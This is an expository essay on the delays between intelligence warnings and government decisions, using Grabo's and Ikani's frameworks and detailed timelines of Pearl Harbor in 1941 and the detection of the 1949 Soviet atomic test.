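# How long governments take to act on intelligence warnings: past security crises and the case of fast AI progress

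## The stages between a first sign and a decision

An intelligence warning is a judgement that a foreign state or armed group is probably preparing a hostile act. Intelligence services give it to their country's leaders so that the leaders can respond in time. Some delay is unavoidable because somebody has to obtain evidence, work out what it means and bring it to a person with authority, who then has to choose a response and may have to talk to allies first. The warning's usefulness depends largely on how long these steps take. This is true of warnings about an enemy fleet at sea, and it would also be true of a warning about a rival state's sudden advance in artificial intelligence.

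### What a warning is and how it reaches a leader

Cynthia Grabo's *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) describes a warning as a deduction or a belief, distinct from the facts behind it, that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. Grabo was a US intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, and the book condenses a classified textbook she wrote in the early 1970s. A photograph can show tanks on railway wagons, but analysts have to infer whether the tanks are there for an invasion or an exercise, and two competent people can disagree.

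To make the inference less arbitrary, analysts keep lists of steps that an adversary would probably take before a war, such as calling up reservists. In their terms, each step is an indicator, and evidence that the adversary is taking it is an indication.

The evidence comes from collectors, who run satellites, listening stations and agents. In the American system, watch officers in 24-hour centres read the incoming reports and alert the analysts who cover the country concerned. The analysts write assessments, supervisors and other agencies amend them, and the result goes to political leaders and commanders in briefings and written reports. Grabo explained in *Warning Intelligence*, a 1987 introduction for outsiders, that the services rarely if ever issue just one warning. Leaders receive a series of reports over weeks or months, some clearer than others. A president can therefore hear about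 a danger in several briefings without realising that anyone was giving a warning. For this reason, Grabo's rule was that no warning exists until it has reached the policymaker and he knows that he has been warned.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that an adversary is likely to act, without the exact time, place or method, as when a government learns that its neighbour is massing an army. Tactical warning is notice that a specific act is imminent or under way, as when a radar operator sees bombers crossing the coast.

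Tactical warning mainly helps commanders, who can sound the alarm and man the guns. Grabo wrote in *Strategic Warning* that ten minutes, or even three hours, gives political leaders little time to reach new decisions and carry them out. Strategic warning gives leaders time to mobilise, negotiate or threaten. Jack Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's centre for intelligence analysis, compares it to the position of a householder who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still fit better locks. Strategic warning also makes tactical warning easier to recognise. Before North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, US intelligence had not expected a war, so analysts mistook the final troop movements they detected for exercises.

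*The Warning Renaissance* (Johnathan Proctor, 2024) surveyed the American literature and found no agreed meaning for "strategic warning" or "tactical warning". Some writers divide them by the time left before the attack, some by how specific the threat is, and others by whether the message goes to the president or to a commander in the field. Any definition leaves awkward cases. Soviet forces invaded Czechoslovakia shortly before midnight on 20 August 1968, and Grabo asks which kind of warning a message sent that afternoon would have been. Proctor would retire both terms, but the distinction is worth keeping for measuring delay. A government can have years of strategic warning and no tactical warning, so a delay measured from one cannot fairly be compared with a delay measured from the other.

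### Four stages and execution time

The delay between evidence and decision has four stages. Collection is obtaining the evidence and getting it to someone who can interpret it. Analysis is interpreting it, dissemination is getting the result to those who can act, and choice is deciding what to do. Execution time runs from the decision to its first effect.

Grabo thought that weak analysis, more often than the poor collection outsiders tend to blame, was the main cause of failed warnings, partly because a crisis overwhelms analysts. She reckoned that a tenfold rise in the reports an analyst ought to deal with was not unusual, and it comes when everyone is tired and superiors want more briefings.

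Dissemination can take longer than either. Nikki Ikani's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) traces the warning about Russian interference in the 2016 US election. Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014. It told the US National Security Agency in 2015, and the NSA passed the warning to the FBI that summer. The hackers had entered the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the party's governing body. In September an FBI agent telephoned the committee, and the switchboard put him through to a general help desk. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016. The CIA briefed the White House on the wider Russian operation in August, about a year after analysts had identified the intruders and after WikiLeaks had published 20,000 of the stolen emails.

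The choice stage begins when the leader receives the warning. It includes consultation with allies, since the government is now deciding what to do and with whom. Davis writes that officials hesitate even over sound warnings because they have other pressing business, they remember false alarms (warnings of threats that did not exist or did not come about), and defensive measures cost money that may be wasted. Proctor repeats a retort attributed to Henry Kissinger, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." On 15 November 1950, a US interagency committee judged that a major Chinese intervention in Korea was likely. Nobody ordered the American and allied troops to halt their advance towards the Chinese border, and the Chinese offensive struck them on 26 November. Grabo still counts this as a failure of warning, because the purpose of a warning is to produce action.

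Execution time is easy to overlook because the debate is over by then, but ships still have to sail and reservists have to reach their units. Ikani cites the political scientist James Wirtz's point that every warning has a critical moment after which it rapidly loses value, because defences take time to mobilise. If a brigade needs seven days to reach the border, an order given six days before the attack is too late, however good the intelligence was. The US Defense Warning Network, a group of military intelligence offices, bases its model of warning on the same idea. Proctor describes its four watch levels, which run from a general environment for crisis to an imminent crisis. With each level, the threat becomes clearer and the room for preventive decisions shrinks.

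### An invented example, with the clock running

Suppose a satellite photographs new fuel stores near a border on day 0. The image waits in a queue and reaches analysts on day 4. They compare it with older pictures, argue about whether the neighbour is preparing for an exercise or an attack, and conclude on day 14 that it is preparing to attack. Editing and clearance take three days, so the president hears on day 17. She is not persuaded and asks for a second source. Collectors need five days to intercept a military order, analysts need two to interpret it, and the new briefing reaches her a day later, on day 25. Her diplomats have been talking to two allies since day 20. The allies agree on day 28, and that day she orders a brigade to the border. Its first battalion arrives on day 35.

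| Clock reading | What it marks | Day in the example |
|---|---|---|
| First sign | The earliest evidence in the hands of any part of the government that, in hindsight, pointed to the threat | 0 |
| Recognition | The responsible analysts conclude that the threat is real | 14 |
| Leader told | The warning reaches the person with authority to decide | 17 |
| Decision | That person chooses a response | 28 |
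| First effect | The response begins to change the situation | 35 |

The times for each stage add up to 36 days: nine of collection, twelve of analysis, four of dissemination and eleven of choice. But only 28 days passed between the photograph and the order, because the total counts eight days twice. When the president asked for more evidence, she sent the process back to collection, and the eight days of that second round all fell within the eleven days of choice. The allied talks also overlapped with the second round. If the diplomats had waited for the new briefing before starting their eight days of talks, the decision would have come on day 33.

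The same five readings apply to every historical case, though some are harder to take than others. Recognition is the hardest to pin down. Grabo observed that in one crisis after another, a minority of analysts scattered across the agencies had the best judgement while the majority in each agency was wrong. Recognition therefore counts only from when the people responsible for the assessment reach the conclusion, even if one analyst reached it earlier. "Leader told" is also difficult, because a briefing can mention a danger in wording too weak for anyone to act on.

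### Where the clock starts

Suppose an archivist later finds an embassy cable, two years older than the photograph, reporting that the neighbour had ordered military bridging equipment. The cable becomes the first sign, and the delay before the decision grows from 28 days to more than two years, although nobody behaved any differently.

According to Grabo, early indications usually arrive weeks before a crisis, quite often months or even years before, and reports that seemed doubtful or ridiculous on arrival take on meaning once the threat is plain. Measuring response time from the first sign therefore tends to make governments look slow. Starting from when the threat was recognized is fairer to leaders, but it leaves out any time analysts lost before then.

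The length of a warning can depend heavily on which sign is counted as the first, as the Chinese attack in Korea shows. On 3 October 1950 Chinese officials told the Indian ambassador in Peking that China would enter the war if US and UN forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line that had divided the two Koreas. The Americans had 54 days between that message and the Chinese offensive, but only 31 from about 26 October, when they first detected Chinese troops in Korea, and 11 from the committee's judgement of 15 November. The range is wider for slower dangers. Britain's national risk assessment placed a major public health catastrophe in its top tier in 2010, as Ikani notes. The country had about a decade to prepare for COVID-19 if the count starts with that assessment, but a few months at most if it starts with the outbreak in late 2019.

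### Why waiting may not bring better evidence

The president in the example asked for more evidence, which seems prudent. The request rests on the assumption that the signs of an attack grow clearer as the attack approaches. The US national estimate of 1966 rested on the same assumption when it concluded that intelligence was unlikely to give warning of a Soviet attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all.

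Grabo argued that there are often fewer signs of an attack in the last days before it than in the preceding weeks, and sometimes an apparent lull. The most visible preparations, the movements of divisions and supplies, begin weeks or months ahead. Once they are complete, the attacker can strike at almost any time. The remaining steps are staff conferences, the issue of ammunition and the final orders, which are all easy to hide.

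The date is also the easiest part of a plan to change. Grabo cites figures from Barton Whaley, a researcher at MIT, on 162 operations with a planned date of attack. About 44 per cent started late, 5 per cent started early and only 51 per cent kept to schedule, so a spy who had stolen the original plan would have named the right day only about half the time. In the winter of 1939–40, Colonel Hans Oster of German counterintelligence told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin nearly every date that Hitler set for attacking in the west. Hitler is said to have postponed 29 times. Oster's reports were accurate, but the postponements made them look like false alarms to the people who received them. When he gave a week's notice of the real date, 10 May 1940, the Dutch did not even alert their forces.

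Analysts can also withdraw a warning they still believe because their readers doubt it. From the first week of October 1969, the weekly US warning report forecast a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. After eight weeks the analysts dropped the forecast because readers had begun to question it, though they still believed it themselves. They renewed it in mid-January on fresh evidence, and the offensive came in mid-February. In another case, the forecasters remained confident but could not tell exactly when the attack would come. By August 1945 the Japanese army in Manchuria had watched the Soviet build-up for seven months and had correctly judged that an attack could come at any time after 1 August, but it had no immediate warning when the Soviets struck on the night of 8 August.

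Grabo concluded that analysts have a good chance of judging whether an enemy is preparing to attack, a poorer chance of judging when the preparations will be complete, and the poorest chance of predicting the day of the attack. A leader who waits for that date, or for proof that her textbook calls "absolutely unobtainable", may be waiting for something that will not arrive. She says that her examples are representative, but they are all conventional attacks, in which forces have to gather before they move. A threat that doesn't require a large buildup may have no early, visible phase to detect.

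### Degrees of success

Ikani objects to sorting warnings into those that worked and those that failed, because people apply these labels afterwards, usually based on how things turned out and without stating a standard. The labels also don't show where the process broke down, so reformers may fix the wrong part. For example, if ministers ignored a threat that analysts had seen and reported clearly, adding satellites would not fix the problem.

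Ikani instead grades each case on three dimensions: analytical (whether the threat assessment was accurate and timely), process (whether the warning reached the right people) and political (whether those people were receptive to it). Each dimension has five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure and complete failure. Full success requires that leaders received the warning while it was still useful, understood it, took it seriously and knew that it was up to them to consider a response, but not that anyone prevented the event.

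| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 in the United Kingdom | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| The EU and Russia's annexation of Crimea, 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The dimensions match the stages of delay fairly well: analytical covers collection and analysis, process covers dissemination, and political covers choice. The American row includes both a full success and a significant failure, which a single verdict would hide. The full success grade looks generous, because the agencies had identified a break-in in 2015, but Ikani cites no forecast from that year that the hackers would publish what they stole.

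The grades don't include durations, and the lines between them are a matter of judgement. The EU's consulate in Crimea did not explicitly report Russian troop movements until January and February 2014, and Russia annexed the peninsula in March. Ikani calls the passage of those warnings to European ministers a near success. Someone judging mainly by how many weeks the ministers had left might well grade it lower.

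## Pearl Harbor, 1941: warnings that arrived too late

On Sunday 7 December 1941, at 7:55 a.m. in Hawaii (1:25 p.m. in Washington), more than 300 Japanese aircraft from six carriers attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor. According to the Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), a panel of both houses of Congress, they caused 3,435 casualties and sank or badly damaged eight battleships in less than two hours. A small circle of officials in Washington had been reading Japan's diplomatic telegrams for months. Eight official investigations followed the attack. According to *West Wind Clear*, a National Security Agency history (Hanyok and Mowry, 2008), they preserved papers that clerks would ordinarily have destroyed, so historians can time many of the warnings step by step.

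### The queue for translation

Magic was the American name for intelligence drawn from Japanese diplomatic telegrams. Admiral Kent Hewitt's 1945 inquiry for the Navy recorded in *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack* that the Army and Navy pooled their intercepts in Washington and alternated days decrypting and translating them. They could not read the Japanese navy's codes, so they relied on traffic analysis to follow its fleet, locating ships from their call signs and the direction of their radio signals.

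Tokyo sent its most important telegrams to ambassadors in a cipher the Americans called Purple, and American translators often finished them the same day. Telegrams to and from the consulates mostly used lesser codes and could wait weeks for translation. On 24 September the Foreign Ministry told its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships were in each. The US Army translated this request on 9 October. A day later the Navy translated a message from Honolulu that set up a code for reporting the ships' positions.

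Most of the telegrams below come from Hewitt's inquiry. The May report is in the collection that Congress published as *Japanese Messages Concerning Military Installations, Ship Movements, Etc*.

| Telegram | Sent | Translated | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu lists the warships in harbour | 26 May | 24 July | 59 |
| Tokyo asks for the grid | 24 September | 9 October | 15 |
| Tokyo wants ship reports twice a week | 15 November | 3 December | 18 |
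| Tokyo asks about ships in certain areas of the harbour | 18 November | 5 December | 17 |
| Tokyo gives its ambassadors a final deadline for talks (Purple) | 22 November | 22 November | 0 |
| Tokyo asks about balloons and nets protecting the fleet | 2 December | 30 December | 28 |
| Honolulu sees an opportunity for a surprise attack | 6 December | 8 December | 2 |

The Army's listening station at Fort Shafter, on Oahu, picked up the telegram of 2 December. Nobody there decrypted such traffic, so the station mailed it to Washington, where it arrived on 23 December.

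On 3 December the consul sent Tokyo a system for signalling ship departures with a sailboat, radio advertisements and lights in beach houses. A Navy translator in Washington, Mrs Edgers, had a rough translation of the message by 1 p.m. on 6 December, but her section put it aside to work on a long diplomatic message and finished the translation on 11 December.

That same Saturday, the consul reported that Pearl Harbor had no barrage balloons and that there was "considerable opportunity left to take advantage for a surprise attack". He added that he was still looking into the battleships' lack of torpedo nets. A few hours later he reported that the fleet did not seem to be flying any reconnaissance. An Army station in San Francisco intercepted both telegrams and sent them to Washington by teletype. Captain Laurance Safford, who ran the Navy's codebreaking section, later estimated that decrypting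 the first would have taken about an hour and a half, and the second less than an hour.

### What secrecy kept from Hawaii

Washington had the translation 59 days before the attack, so the translation queue cannot explain why nobody in Hawaii knew about the grid. Washington showed Magic to very few people because Japan would have changed its codes if it had learned that the Americans were reading its telegrams. The Army sent none of it to Hawaii because it doubted that its own codes were secure, while the Navy occasionally sent paraphrases. The Navy's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor had orders to concentrate on Japanese naval systems and left the diplomatic traffic to Washington.

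*Intelligence at Pearl Harbor*, written in August 1946 by an officer at the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, reviews a congressional committee's findings on intelligence. According to the review, the committee thought it was reasonable to withhold the full Magic traffic from field commanders, but that they should have received the relevant parts as estimates. The committee did not think the messages about ship positions amounted to a bombing plan, but it thought Hawaii should have received them because they showed a particular interest in the fleet's base. No senior officer in Washington had recognized their importance at the time.

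The Navy also failed to share information with the Army on Oahu. On 2 December Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, learned that naval intelligence had no reliable information on four Japanese carriers. He accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. Dorn (1995) notes in the *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* that Kimmel did not tell General Walter Short, whose Army command was responsible for defending the base.

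Legal limits also delayed intelligence collection in Honolulu. The law barred cable companies from disclosing the consulate's telegrams, and the local naval intelligence officer obtained copies only on 5 December, after appealing to the president of the radio company RCA. The copies included the consul's signalling system, which Kimmel's codebreakers solved on 10 December.

### A warning that arrived in time

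The Navy Department's dispatch of 27 November reached Kimmel the same day and began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." The department expected an aggressive move within the next few days, probably a landing in the Philippines, Thailand or the Malay peninsula, or possibly Borneo, and ordered Kimmel to carry out a defensive deployment. General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, sent Short a similar warning and ordered him to carry out reconnaissance.

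Short thought the order must be misworded. He assumed that the Navy was already flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel assumed that the Army would put its radar, anti-aircraft guns and fighters on alert, but neither was true. Short told Washington he had prepared against sabotage, but nobody there followed up.

The war warning did not circulate widely within Kimmel's command. Admiral Patrick Bellinger, who commanded the fleet's patrol planes in December, had helped write an estimate in March that foresaw a surprise air attack on the fleet. He told Hewitt's inquiry that he had never seen the warning or learned its contents. Admiral Newton, who took the carrier Lexington and seven other warships to sea in early December, had not seen it either.

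Congress concluded that Kimmel and Short had enough information to make a correct estimate. That seems fair about the danger of war, but less so about where Japan would attack, because the dispatch named several likely targets and Hawaii was not among them.

### 6 and 7 December, hour by hour

Hawaiian time was then five and a half hours behind Washington's.

| Washington | Hawaii | Event |
|---|---|---|
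| **6 December** | | |
| By 3:00 p.m. | 9:30 a.m. | The Navy Department has thirteen parts of a fourteen-part Japanese message |
| 6:28 p.m. | 12:58 p.m. | The consul files his telegram about a surprise attack |
| 9:30 p.m. | 4:00 p.m. | President Roosevelt reads the thirteen parts |
| **7 December** | | |
| By 7:00 a.m. | 1:30 a.m. | The Navy has decrypted the instruction to deliver the message at one o'clock |
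| About 10:30 a.m. | 5:00 a.m. | The Navy's chief receives the translation |
| About noon | 6:30 a.m. | Marshall's warning goes to the War Department's message centre |
| 12:15 p.m. | 6:45 a.m. | The destroyer Ward reports a submarine |
| 12:32 p.m. | 7:02 a.m. | Army radar at Opana detects aircraft |
| 12:42 p.m. | 7:12 a.m. | Naval headquarters receives the Ward's report |
| 1:03 p.m. | 7:33 a.m. | Marshall's warning reaches Honolulu |
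| 1:25 p.m. | 7:55 a.m. | The attack begins |
| 5:15 p.m. | 11:45 a.m. | Short's signals officer receives Marshall's warning |

The long message was Japan's reply to an American proposal of 26 November. Lieutenant Commander Alvin Kramer of naval intelligence took the first thirteen parts, which rejected the proposal, to the White House that evening. Roosevelt said this meant war, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence*. The Army's codebreakers agreed and felt sure American forces would be on full alert. The secretaries of state, war and the navy arranged to meet at ten the next morning. Marshall did not see the thirteen parts that night, and his intelligence chief, General Sherman Miles, later took full responsibility for that.

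The fourteenth part broke off the negotiations, and a separate telegram told the ambassador to deliver the whole reply at 1:00 p.m. Washington time, which was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii. The Navy had decrypted the telegram by 7:00 a.m. in Washington but had no Japanese translator on duty, so it sent the telegram to the Army. The translation came back between 9:00 and 10:20, while Kramer was out delivering the fourteenth part. He took the translation to the office of Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, at about 10:30, but it could have arrived up to three and a half hours earlier if the Navy had had a translator on duty.

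After talking to Stark, Marshall wrote a warning for Short and other commanders. He could have telephoned, but according to *Pearl Harbor*, a history on a website for radio amateurs, he thought the scrambler telephone was insecure and gave the message centre a written text. Static kept the Army's radio from reaching Honolulu, so the signal officer used a commercial telegraph line to San Francisco, and RCA relayed the message by radio. Marshall testified in 1945 that he had not ordered this route and had assumed the centre would use the fastest one (O'Leary and Jones, 1945, *Marshall questioned on delay due to sending final warning through commercial channels*).

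A messenger delivered the telegram to Short's signals officer almost four hours after the attack began. According to a memorandum from Miles, summarised in the December 1945 press report *Alert Message Delayed*, Short's staff did not have the decoded text until about seven hours after the attack. Hewitt's inquiry put the decoding at about four hours after the attack.

In Hawaii, the destroyer Ward had sighted a periscope near the harbour entrance at 6:37 and dropped depth charges three minutes later. Its report took 27 minutes to reach headquarters. According to the U.S. Navy, officers there treated it like the many submarine contacts of the past year, all of them unconfirmed. Navy Secretary Frank Knox reported that Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the naval district, wondered whether it might be the start of an attack but dismissed the idea because of those earlier contacts. The Joint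 Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack printed Knox's report in its hearings.

At 7:02 two Army privates at the Opana radar station saw a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They telephoned the Army's information centre, where the duty officer, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, took the call at about 7:20. He was expecting American bombers from California and told them not to worry. He had not heard about the submarine the Ward had attacked, because no one had told the Army.

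### Signals and noise

The best-known explanation for the surprise comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962). Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, divided the evidence into signals, which pointed to the coming attack, and noise, which was irrelevant or conflicting information. Several agencies held parts of the evidence, but nobody combined them. Bureaucracy slowed some signals, and security rules kept others from the people who needed them. Many more were hard to pick out because so much other evidence pointed to an attack on Siberia or Southeast Asia. The History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that, in her account, earlier false alarms had made the country less alert, and American planners struggled to believe that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

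The consular telegrams fit this account well. In November the translators were also reading Japanese enquiries about ships and aircraft at Manila and Seattle, so another question about Pearl Harbor was easy to take for routine spying. Much of the noise was also accurate. Japan was about to invade Malaya and the Philippines, and the war warning was right about that, but good evidence of those attacks made it harder to notice the one planned for Pearl Harbor.

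Her account explains less about the final day, because noise was not the reason that the Navy had no translator on Sunday morning or that Marshall's warning went by commercial telegraph. The Americans had also intercepted Japanese naval messages in 1941 that they could not read at the time. Parker examined these messages in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, an NSA history, and concluded that the Navy's analysts might have predicted the attack if they had been able to decrypt and translate them.

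### Which messages would have changed a decision

Some of the missing messages would probably have made no difference. Tokyo had arranged to insert false weather phrases into its news broadcasts to signal that relations with a country were about to break down. Safford insisted that the Navy had picked up the phrase for the United States, "east wind rain", days before the attack, but investigators never found a copy. Hewitt's inquiry reasoned that Kimmel would have learned nothing new from the message, since he already knew from the war warning to expect hostilities.

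The grid request is a stronger candidate, but only together with the later telegrams. Kimmel had already written in February that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. Tokyo's request for the position of each ship, followed by reminders in November, would have given him a reason to treat that possibility as current. We can only guess whether he would then have started long-range patrols.

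The consul's telegram about a surprise attack is the strongest example of a warning that arrived too late. He filed it almost nineteen hours before the bombing. Safford estimated that codebreakers could have decrypted it by about 8:00 p.m. in Washington, or 2:30 p.m. in Hawaii, if they had started at once. Translating and debating it would have taken longer, but Kimmel could still have received it that evening, in time to man the guns and send up patrols at dawn. Officers would first have had to take a consul's opinion seriously and risk the secrecy of Magic to pass it on.

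Marshall's warning would have had less effect. If he had telephoned it at noon, Short would have had about 85 minutes before the attack. The message did not mention an attack on Hawaii, and Marshall wrote in it that he did not know what the one o'clock deadline meant. Short had already responded to one warning of war by guarding against saboteurs, and he could have done so again. If he had understood the message as a warning of an air attack, gun crews could have been at their posts when the first planes arrived.

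The radar contact was the clearest sign of an air attack, but it left the least time to respond. Short's aircraft were on four hours' notice, so even if Tyler had sounded the alarm at 7:20, most of the fighters would still have been on the ground at 7:55.

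## Secret nuclear projects: the Soviet test of 1949 and Syria's reactor in 2007

The memory of the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor helped to create the system that detected the first Soviet atomic test. Lewis Strauss, who had joined the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor". Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked on detection at the Naval Research Laboratory, recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that Strauss asked in April 1947 what the armed forces were doing to detect a Soviet test and learned that they were doing nothing. That September General Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, gave the job to the air force. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified papers on the case, writes that an interim network was running routinely by the spring of 1949, only months before the Soviet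 test.

| Date | Days after the test | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 1949 | 0 | The Soviet Union explodes a bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan |
| 3 September | 5 | An American aircraft collects radioactive dust |
| 7 September | 9 | A laboratory identifies products of nuclear fission |
| 9 September | 11 | The CIA director reports a possible atomic explosion |
| 19 September | 21 | An expert panel concludes that it was a bomb |
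| 23 September | 25 | President Truman announces the explosion |
| 19 October | 51 | Truman approves more production of nuclear material |
| 31 January 1950 | 155 | Truman orders work on the hydrogen bomb |
| 14 April 1950 | 228 | Officials complete NSC 68, a plan for rearmament |

### A forecast four years out

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates first forecast in 1946 that the Soviet Union would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948, its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, remarks that the forecasts grew more precise and less accurate.

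They had good evidence of a larger programme. In December 1946 a chemical engineer reported that a factory near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had started making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity can separate uranium metal from ore, and nobody had another use for so much of it. With 30 tons a month, the Soviets could have made up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In mid-1947 a source inside the factory produced papers for three railway wagons bound for a Soviet uranium plant.

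In June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium seemed to point to two large plutonium reactors, but they concluded that the Soviets lacked the ore to run them and that the programme was going badly. Surveys from before the war had shown little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union, and the Western powers controlled most of the supply elsewhere. In fact the Soviets had been mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals since 1946. The analysts also assumed that the Soviets could go no faster than the Americans had. Even their worst-case date for a Soviet bomb, January 1950, was four months too late. They made too little allowance for captured German scientists, for espionage, and for the advantage of knowing that a bomb could work.

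If the calcium counts as the first sign, the United States had about 32 months' notice of the project but no notice of the test. Steury adds that the office was preoccupied with Berlin and with Soviet intentions generally, and that none of its roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

The office repeated its forecast of mid-1953 on 24 August, five days before the explosion, and again on 20 September, 22 days after the explosion and a day after an expert panel had confirmed it. Burr attributes this to the office's limited involvement in scientific intelligence. Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months". That was true of the earliest date in the forecast, but the date his analysts had called most probable was nearly four years too late.

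### From the filter paper to the president

On 3 September 1949 an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, carrying filter papers to catch dust from the upper air. The crew exposed one paper for three hours at 18,000 feet, east of the Kamchatka peninsula. In Alaska it registered 85 radioactive counts a minute, and a second paper from the same flight registered 153. The air force had lowered its alert level from 100 counts to 50 on 1 August (Gordin, *To Catch a Bug*, 2009). Under the old level, only the second paper would have raised an alarm.

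This was the system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 all had natural causes such as earthquakes. At Pearl Harbor, a year of unconfirmed submarine contacts had led officers to doubt the Ward's report. According to Northrup and Rock, two officials of the programme, the detection staff of 1949 had a rule to treat every alert as a possible Soviet test until they could show it had an innocent cause. This rule protected them from the same mistake. They followed it even though a chart left in their operations room from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1953 as the most likely year for a first Soviet test.

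The papers took about three days to reach Tracerlab, a private laboratory in California. At 3:30 a.m. on Wednesday 7 September, Tracerlab telephoned to report that it had found barium and cerium, and before nine it reported molybdenum as well. These were products of nuclear fission, so the staff could rule out volcanoes, but they could not yet rule out an accident at a reactor. The air force sent up every plane it could. By 16 September it had flown 92 extra missions and gathered more than 500 radioactive samples.

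Hillenkoetter's note of 9 September, *Report of Surveillance* (Hillenkoetter, 1949), offered four explanations for the radioactivity: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet bomb plant. It mentioned an eruption in northern Japan on 2 September as a possible source. Tracerlab had found fission products two days before the note was sent. Lynch (2019), in *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test*, counts the note as the first sign that Truman received, and dates the confirmation to 12 days later. The note fits the earlier definition of a briefing too weak to act on, because the president heard of a Soviet bomb only as one of four possibilities.

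That same Friday the radioactive air was leaving North America, and the British were best placed to sample it next. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, describes how the air force asked Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, shortly after five that afternoon whether to tell them. Telling the British might break the law on atomic secrets, but waiting even a day might lose the samples. Wilson had no time to seek advice, and at six he telephoned the British representative, who spent most of the night exchanging teletype messages with London. The next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September, so Wilson's decision probably saved some of the evidence.

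The Navy was meanwhile collecting rainwater, and its instruments in Washington picked up radioactivity on 10 September. Chemists analysed the next rainfall, on the 13th, and much stronger samples from Kodiak in Alaska. They concluded that the fission had occurred no earlier than 24 August. Their method did not depend on the aircraft, so a shared error was less likely.

By 14 September most of the officials who knew about the samples were convinced, but Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, was not. His deputy for atomic energy, William Webster, told him that 95 per cent of the experts accepted the evidence, but Johnson sided with the other 5 per cent. On 8 September Webster had proposed a panel of eminent scientists, partly because he thought people who expected years of American monopoly would find the news hard to accept. Some of the government had not heard about the alert. Northrup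 and Rock recall that a Defense Department research board decided that week to cut the detection budget, and by 16 September it had ordered a stop to further spending. The detection office persuaded the board's chairman to reverse the order.

The panel met on 19 September under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. A British delegation also attended. The panel questioned the scientists in the morning and by early afternoon had agreed unanimously that the evidence was "consistent with" the explosion of an atomic bomb. The clearest date for recognition of the test is 19 September, although most of the specialists had reached the same view five days earlier.

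### Four days over an announcement

The commissioners wanted Truman to announce the news at once. About 300 people already knew, and the commissioners thought a leak was inevitable. They sent a military aircraft to fetch their chairman, David Lilienthal, from his holiday on Martha's Vineyard, and he saw the president on 20 September. Truman wanted to wait because Britain had just devalued the pound, the United States faced possible strikes, and the United Nations General Assembly was in session. He also told Lilienthal that he was not certain the Russians had the bomb.

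Savage (1949), a State Department official, recorded that Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign minister, both advised against announcing the test. Savage and his colleagues began drafting answers for the public on the evening of the 19th because they believed the president would speak soon. They heard on the 21st that he was not ready, and at nine on the morning of the 23rd that he would make the announcement at eleven.

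In between, Truman had gone through the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. On the 22nd he told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that he would speak the next day. Northrup and Rock say instead that a rumour about to reach the newspapers forced the White House to release the statement. The rumour may have determined the hour of the release, but by Hewlett and Duncan's account Truman had already chosen the day. His statement (Truman Library, 1949) refers to "an atomic explosion" and does not use the word "bomb". Hewlett and Duncan suspect that the wording reflected his remaining doubts.

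The debris took five of the 25 days between the test and its announcement to drift to where an aircraft could collect it. Four more days passed before the laboratory had a result. It then took twelve days to establish that the source was a bomb and four to decide whether to announce it. The delay probably did the United States no harm, since the test was over before the first sample was collected and no response could have undone it.

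### Four months to choose the hydrogen bomb

The quickest policy response was a plan to expand the production of nuclear material, which officials had begun drafting before the test. Truman approved it on 19 October, 26 days after his announcement, while the decision on the hydrogen bomb took five times as long.

The hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, would use an ordinary atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Designers expected it to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb. A few scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea for years, but nobody knew whether it would work. On 30 September Strauss drafted a memorandum to his fellow commissioners calling for a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain the lead. He sent it to Lilienthal on 5 October and had lunch that day with Admiral Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of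 the National Security Council. Souers then found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super, and that the president wanted the question brought to him quickly.

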